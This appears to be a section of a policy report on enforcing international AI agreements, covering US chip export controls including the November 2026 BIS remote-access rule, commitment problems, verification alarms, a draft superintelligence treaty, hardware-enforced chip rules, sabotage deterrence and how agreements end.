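| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of the world's AI computing | End of 2025 | Some compete with the AI companies they would have to punish |

Taiwan comes closest to having leverage over the United States. It still makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026) and packages nearly all of them (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). But its government needs American protection, so a threat to stop supplying American companies would hardly be credible.

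The United States can't stop China from getting advanced chipmaking machines if the Netherlands and Japan sell them. According to Mondaq, a bill called the MATCH Act would require allies to match American controls on this equipment or face controls that apply beyond American borders. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The proposal suggests that allies were not already following every American control.

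Cloud companies could act fastest, because they can suspend a customer's account without waiting for a government. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies' combined share of the world's AI computing rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so a developer that lost one provider might find another. The providers would have to refuse service together, which could raise antitrust problems without a government order.

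### The American rule on renting chips abroad

One government can limit foreign companies' access to computing power without an agreement. On 16 November 2026, BIS, the American export-control agency, released a rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent outside China, and China never consented to it. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

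Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the new rule will keep companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's top speed:

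TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits in each number

The factor of 2 counts multiplying and adding as separate operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these multiply-and-add pairs per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

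758 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days, or one of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a year, at 40% utilisation. The chips would draw less than 1 MW, so they would probably not be visible in satellite images. The United States therefore relies on business records to find them.

The seller has to collect those records by getting information from the data centre about its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The limit also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, but systems that generate text,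 images or software are not.

Chips that are already abroad can also come under the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts providing more than the permitted amount to these companies, the operator or another party to the change must get BIS's permission. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

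Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips into Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved organisations.

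### What the rule leaves to allies and data centres

The US Bureau of Industry and Security writes the chip export rule, judges violations and chooses the response, but it leaves much of the checking to others, including data centre operators. A data centre in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers, but it now has to find out who owns those customers and add up the computing it provides to restricted ones across linked sites. An operator that checks carefully may lose a profitable customer, so it has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor whose client can replace it.

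Host governments have to decide how much to help with enforcement. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures could also help a future treaty body build a chip register if Malaysia agreed to share them.

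The rule has at least two gaps. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips there. Also, ten unconnected data centres could each rent out 700 H100s and stay below the limit. Using them together for one training run might count as linking them, but the operators might not know that their customer was doing this.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access. BIS now says that some of these rental arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

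### How well did earlier chip controls hold?

Earlier controls seem to have restricted China's hardware much more than its models. China's share of computing power is low compared with its share of chips, which fits what American officials intended, but nobody knows what its share of computing power would have been without the controls. Chinese models have stayed within about seven months of American ones.

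Some computing power also reached Chinese companies by other routes. After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review attributes this to data centres that rented computing to China, and probably to smuggling as well. An estimate based on customs records may count a chip in Malaysia after it has been smuggled into China.

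Heffernan also reports accusations that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

The controls themselves have changed often.

| Date | American action | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Begins to expand controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Tighter |
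| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce that system | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| December 2025 | Approves sales of some advanced chips to China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Reviews some exports to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

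The United States loosened its export controls four times in about eight months. Its suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it (BIS, 2025). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) ended the presumption that license applications for some chips would be denied. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to American users. If Chinese buyers reached that cap, they would receive a third of the combined US and Chinese supply of that product, far more than China's recent share of computing power.

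The size of the penalties also limits enforcement. According to Mondaq, the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a violator gained the full value of the transaction, a fine of twice that value would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were above 50%. Most sellers gain less, so a smaller chance would deter them, but a buyer that badly wants to train a model may value the chips at far more than their price. Serious violators can also go to prison or lose the right to trade in American technology.

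The remote-access rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December 2026, so its effect on Chinese companies is not yet known.

### Why a stronger party may be harder to trust

A party that can easily punish others may also find it easy to break its own promises. A weaker party has to consider this before signing, because a deal that limits its AI development could leave it more vulnerable if the stronger party cheats.

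For example, suppose that for the weaker party, a deal is worth 3 if the stronger party keeps it, 0 if the stronger party betrays it, and an open race is worth 1. The weaker party does better by signing if it thinks the stronger party is more than 33% likely to keep its word. If betrayal would threaten the weaker party's survival and is worth −5, that threshold rises to 75%. Inspections and penalties aimed at the weaker party don't make it more confident that the stronger party will keep its word.

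In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI would necessarily give the United States that ability, but fear of it alone might tempt an adversary to attack first.

A promise made today may mean little after such a large shift in power. A financial loss that would be serious now could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown greatly because of AI. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what current leaders want.

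Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they cost something.

| Signal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Make a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken | A dominant state may not need its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Pay a cost now that can't be recovered | An aggressive state would also pay, to buy time |
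| Installment costs | Commit to costs that continue whatever happens | An aggressive state would also pay these |
| Reducible costs | Put assets in escrow and get them back only by keeping the promise | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

They consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because these would give the stronger party a material reason to keep its word. But such costs have little precedent, and governments might refuse to put enough at stake.

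A more ambitious approach would make the threatening action impossible, for example by building AI systems that are incapable of helping attack another country or that always refuse to. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable. The adversary would also have to confirm that there were no hidden systems without the restriction, and that the permitted systems would not help invent new weapons or build less restricted successors.

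Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain decisive power and use it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the adversary is unsure and several measures together might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance might need to last only until the weaker state caught up. Their argument is theoretical, so it can't show which measures Chinese officials would believe. It also concerns attacks on a country's survival, which are much more extreme than violations such as exceeding a limit on training.

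The commitment problem also affects ordinary deals about chips. If the United States offered chips in return for limits on Chinese training, China would have to believe that the supply would continue. Frequent changes in American policy give it reason to doubt that. Delivering the chips in advance would reassure China, but the United States would then have less to withhold. Smaller, regular deliveries would limit how much either side could lose at once.

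Finke assumes, pessimistically, that a major power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, since other penalties would hardly hurt it. Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that reputation would restrain the strongest party least when its advantage was greatest. Finke also mentions a more favourable arrangement, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. This arrangement would give China some direct power over the United States, but the two countries have no such system.

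### How long would each lever last?

Cutting off a country's chip supply mainly limits future growth in its computing capacity. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if China started with 10% of world capacity and added no chips from any source, its share would fall to 3% in one year and below 1% in two.

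China would still have the chips it started with. Its 10% share of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is about 1.7 million. Only 6% of those could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP training run from the earlier example in 29 days. Cutting off supplies could therefore make China fall further behind, but it could not stop China from exceeding a limit that was within reach of its existing chips.

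Chinese chip production will further weaken US chip controls as a means of enforcement. Stanford HAI describes Huawei chips' share of computing as small but growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing, measured by power use, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. It gives Europe about 5% and other countries outside the United States about 11%, which leaves the United States with 69%. On these assumptions, the United States would still dominate AI computing, but if China made most of its new chips itself, US chip controls could lose force long before the United States lost its lead.

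Losing access to the newest chips may also become less of a disadvantage. Using modelled figures, Epoch AI estimates that each Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the H200's capacity to run agents, whereas its successor, the VR200, will have about 2.2 times the GB300's. In a test with a real AI model, the GB300 achieved only about half of its estimated capacity.

Cutting off chip sales to China can also weaken the leverage they provide, because it guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market at home. Control over chipmaking machines may provide leverage for longer, because China would have to replace whole production lines, but this depends on the Netherlands and Japan continuing to cooperate.

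Control over models fades fastest. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, and no government can recall the downloaded copies.

Enforcement also requires leaders who are willing to use their leverage. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that leaders might hesitate to threaten force against a serious violator, which would weaken deterrence. He expects leaders who are worried enough to limit their own AI development to be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That seems reasonable for the leaders who sign a deal, but their successors may be less worried, and a government that joined under pressure may never have shared the concern.

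A deal between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development today. Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train the frontier models listed in one large database, with data through August 2026. Barnett thinks each could bring its allies into an agreement. That would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, or if fewer of them sided clearly with either power. A war between the United States and China would rule out even basic talks.

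The countries covered by the November rule could be an early test. Malaysia and Brazil now need American permission for most imports of advanced AI chips. They will have less reason to put up with this once Chinese companies can offer chips as good as American ones.

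## What happens when a violation of an AI agreement is suspected?

A government that can cut off another's chips still has to decide whether the evidence justifies doing so. Suppose that 5% of the parties to an agreement are cheating, and that a check catches 90% of cheats but also raises a false alarm about 10% of compliant parties. On average, 1,000 checks would include 50 of cheats and 950 of compliant parties, producing 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. About 32% of the alarms (45 of 140) would be correct.

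A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would again flag about 40 of the 45 cheats but only nine or ten of the 95 compliant parties. About 81% of the parties that failed both checks would be cheating. That share also depends on how much cheating the Verifier expected to begin with.

| Chance of cheating before any check | After one alarm | After two alarms | After an alarm and a clean second check |
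|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 1% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |

Two governments can reason correctly from the same alarm and still disagree about whether a violation occurred. A trusting government that initially put the chance of a violation at 5% would think the suspect was probably innocent, while a suspicious one that started at 50% would be 90% sure the suspect was guilty. A second alarm would bring their estimates much closer together, so rivals have good reason to consult and inspect again before anyone imposes a penalty.

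Waiting for the second alarm weakens deterrence less than one might expect. If the parties punish after one alarm, a cheat faces a 90% chance of punishment and a compliant party a 10% chance. If they require two, the chances are 81% and 1%. Complying therefore lowers the chance of punishment by 80 percentage points under either rule. But with monthly checks, a compliant party would on average suffer its first wrongful punishment after 10 months under the first rule and after 100 months, or more than eight years, under the second.

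These figures assume that the two checks fail for different reasons. But a software update might change both a data centre's power use and its network traffic, setting off two kinds of sensor at once. If half of all false alarms had shared causes like this, a double alarm would indicate a real violation only about 44% of the time. A Verifier could therefore follow up a sensor alarm with interviews instead of another sensor.

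If the suspect refuses the second check, the parties could presume that it is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could make the refusal itself a procedural violation, according to Baker and colleagues. The procedural rule is safer because a state may refuse for other reasons. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors partly to protect Saddam Hussein.

A second check also takes time, and 10,000 H100-equivalents can finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under three days. The parties therefore need a temporary measure that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, such as switching off the suspect chips until inspectors finish.

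### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public text on how states might respond to a suspected violation. Its proposed treaty would have an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides only by consensus. A technical body would monitor chips and research and pass everything it learned to both governments.

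| Step | Deadline | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the suspect for an explanation | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Any one party |
| Inspect a suspected site | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | The United States and China |
| Require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | None | The United States and China |
| Take "Protective Actions", which can include military force | None | Any one party, with a review by the council afterwards |

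A single government can take the mildest and harshest steps alone, but the council has to agree on the steps in between. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China could veto an inspection, a finding of a violation and a penalty. The United States would be left with its own intelligence, sanctions and force. A rule that excluded the accused from the vote, like the one for the Montreal Protocol's committee, would give the United States more options, though both governments may reject it.

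The veto would matter less at declared data centres, which inspectors would monitor continuously. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If the technical body couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, although either council member could veto the technical body's decision.

To prevent abuse, the draft would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors sent to a suspected site, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. While the inspectors wait for access, officials could watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

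The provision on Protective Actions is the most dangerous part of the draft. A party may act against a member or a non-member on "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence, but the draft doesn't define how strong that evidence must be. If a single alarm like the one in the example were enough, about two out of three actions would target a compliant party. The definitions add to this risk, because the parties would assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, so a run could break the rule without coming close to superintelligence.

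Scher and colleagues would limit how a government could act against a suspected violator. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. Scher and colleagues argue that states would protect themselves whatever a treaty said, and that an explicit rule deters violators better and is harder to misuse. That is plausible between allies, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been attacked might not wait for the council's review, especially since the attacker could veto its conclusions.

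The draft treats non-members more strictly than most arms control treaties do. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, though a non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member's territory. This gives states a strong reason to join, unless they can make their own chips.

### Chips that enforce the rules

If AI chips could block forbidden work themselves, the parties would have fewer violations to dispute. Aarne and Petrie examine flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a separate security processor is sealed in with each AI chip. The processor can confirm to outsiders what the chip has done, which supports ordinary verification. It can also enforce rules, for example by stopping any training run above a compute threshold unless the model has passed certain safety checks.

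The parties would need to change these rules as AI developed. In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs would all have to sign each update cryptographically. Every update would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update would stop working, so owners couldn't keep old, weaker rules.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one based on rules built into chips. Built-in rules do seem to have an advantage in stability, because no government could drop them overnight. A state with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but it would need time to build up a stock, and the other states could react in the meantime.

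In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie argued that verification agreements deal with cheating better than rules built into chips. Under a verification agreement, the other side can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects the cheating. If the rules are built into the chips, its own chips stay locked while the cheater pulls ahead. That could easily raise the cheater's chance of winning above 74%, the limit in the earlier example of a race with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Built-in rules would be better if a few hours of cheating were decisive, because no response would be fast enough, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible.

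A second problem is that a processor enforcing a rule without outside help would block some harmless work and allow some harmful work. It would need a program to determine whether any given computation is dangerous, but the danger often lies in what somebody later does with the result, which the processor can't detect.

Someone could also tamper with the chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. That would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor and have the device lock if the outputs differed. This would make backdoors much harder to use, but a fault in either processor would lock the device.

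The greatest danger is probably that someone gains control of the rules. If every major state has to sign each update, a state that has secretly escaped the restrictions could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. The parties could prevent this by letting a majority extend the existing rules. But if a majority can also write new rules, it could use them against a minority, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. Governments might also require operating licences for individual chips and withhold them from political opponents.

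Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through verification tools. Aarne and Petrie would let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop working only if all of them agreed. They would also permanently allow some basic computing, such as work on small clusters.

Licences could still be very useful when chips are missing. If 1,000 chips disappear from a register, an honest government has no easy way to prove that it isn't hiding them. It could agree that nobody would renew the chips' licences, and the chips would then stop working wherever they were. This would settle the dispute without a search or a finding of guilt, provided nobody had tampered with the chips.

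### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also try to stop one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government will use sabotage to keep a rival from gaining dominance through AI if it can. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and threaten the survival of other states. Either prospect gives those states a reason to disrupt the project, and the expectation of disruption should deter the rival from starting.

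They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025), describes a similar regime in which states can escalate their response from cyberattacks to destroying data centres. The threat alone might make countries police themselves.

In Gan's model of a mutual pause, the threat to restart a very dangerous race isn't credible. Sabotage would avoid this weakness because disrupting the violator's project doesn't require anyone to race. But sabotage could start a war, so leaders might hesitate to carry out that threat too.

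The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on evidence. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before a project succeeds, relying on intelligence about what the project is and how close it is to finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, which should reduce mistakes. But a state would then be showing its rivals the buildings they were threatening to attack, so the transparency-security trade-off would be especially severe.

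It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. An "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" is not defined by a number of chips or FLOP, and a nervous rival might mistake ordinary commercial development for one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond to different provocations, but they acknowledge that defining the thresholds is an open-ended problem. An agreement with a compute threshold would help by giving both sides the same limit.

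Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing AI infrastructure far from cities to limit deaths from an attack. That would help if deterrence failed, but the attacked state could still retaliate, and a leader might find it easier to order an attack that seemed unlikely to kill civilians.

The historical evidence on whether such threats work is mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran still built up a large stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer check after the attacks of June 2025. Sabotage can therefore delay a programme while making it harder to see what remains.

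Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM mainly by arguing that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone likes it. If so, the practical question is how to make it less dangerous. Their claim is hard to test, because governments keep sabotage plans secret and successful deterrence leaves no attacks to count. MAIM also lacks a way for a wrongly suspected state to clear its name, which is the main thing an agreement with inspections could add.

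### How an agreement ends

A party that no longer likes an agreement can leave openly or stay and cheat, so the rules for ending the agreement affect whether parties comply with it. Finke compares seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. For each, Finke asks whether the parties would meet its condition only when the danger had fallen, whether everyone could verify that they had met it, how much freedom it would leave each state, and how well similar conditions had worked in the past.

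| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
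| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's judgements, and no approach does well on everything. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. A condition based on incidents is easier to check but easier to manipulate. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. A company that wanted to end the limit would have a new reason to hide them.

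A fixed end date is simple, but it can weaken compliance before the deal ends. If the parties know the deal will expire, they have no future cooperation to lose in the last period, so even perfect detection won't deter violations without a separate penalty. Uncertainty about renewal has a milder effect. In the earlier example of a patient party with d = 0.9 and no penalty, an 11% chance of detection was enough to secure compliance. If the deal also had a 20% chance of lapsing in each period for unrelated reasons, the chance of detection would have to be at least 39%. Finke adds that AI developers who were confident the deal would expire could spend its final years preparing for a rapid expansion.

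Governments' views of AI may change quickly, and a government with no acceptable way out of an agreement is more likely to violate it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The notice period should give members time to respond if a non-member starts to catch up.

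States could disagree about what counts as "extraordinary circumstances". The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many states still don't recognise its withdrawal. Finke would omit the clause if no non-member had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would be much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The state would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms would prevent a state from building up its computing capacity inside the agreement and then leaving to race ahead in AI development.

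But stricter exit rules also make honest withdrawal almost as damaging to a state as getting caught cheating. Suppose a state would lose 10 units by leaving openly and 12 by being caught. Even if cheating brought no other benefit, the state would do better to stay and cheat than to leave unless the chance of detection was above 83%. Such rules therefore require better inspections, but the draft lets the United States and China veto inspections of their own suspected sites.
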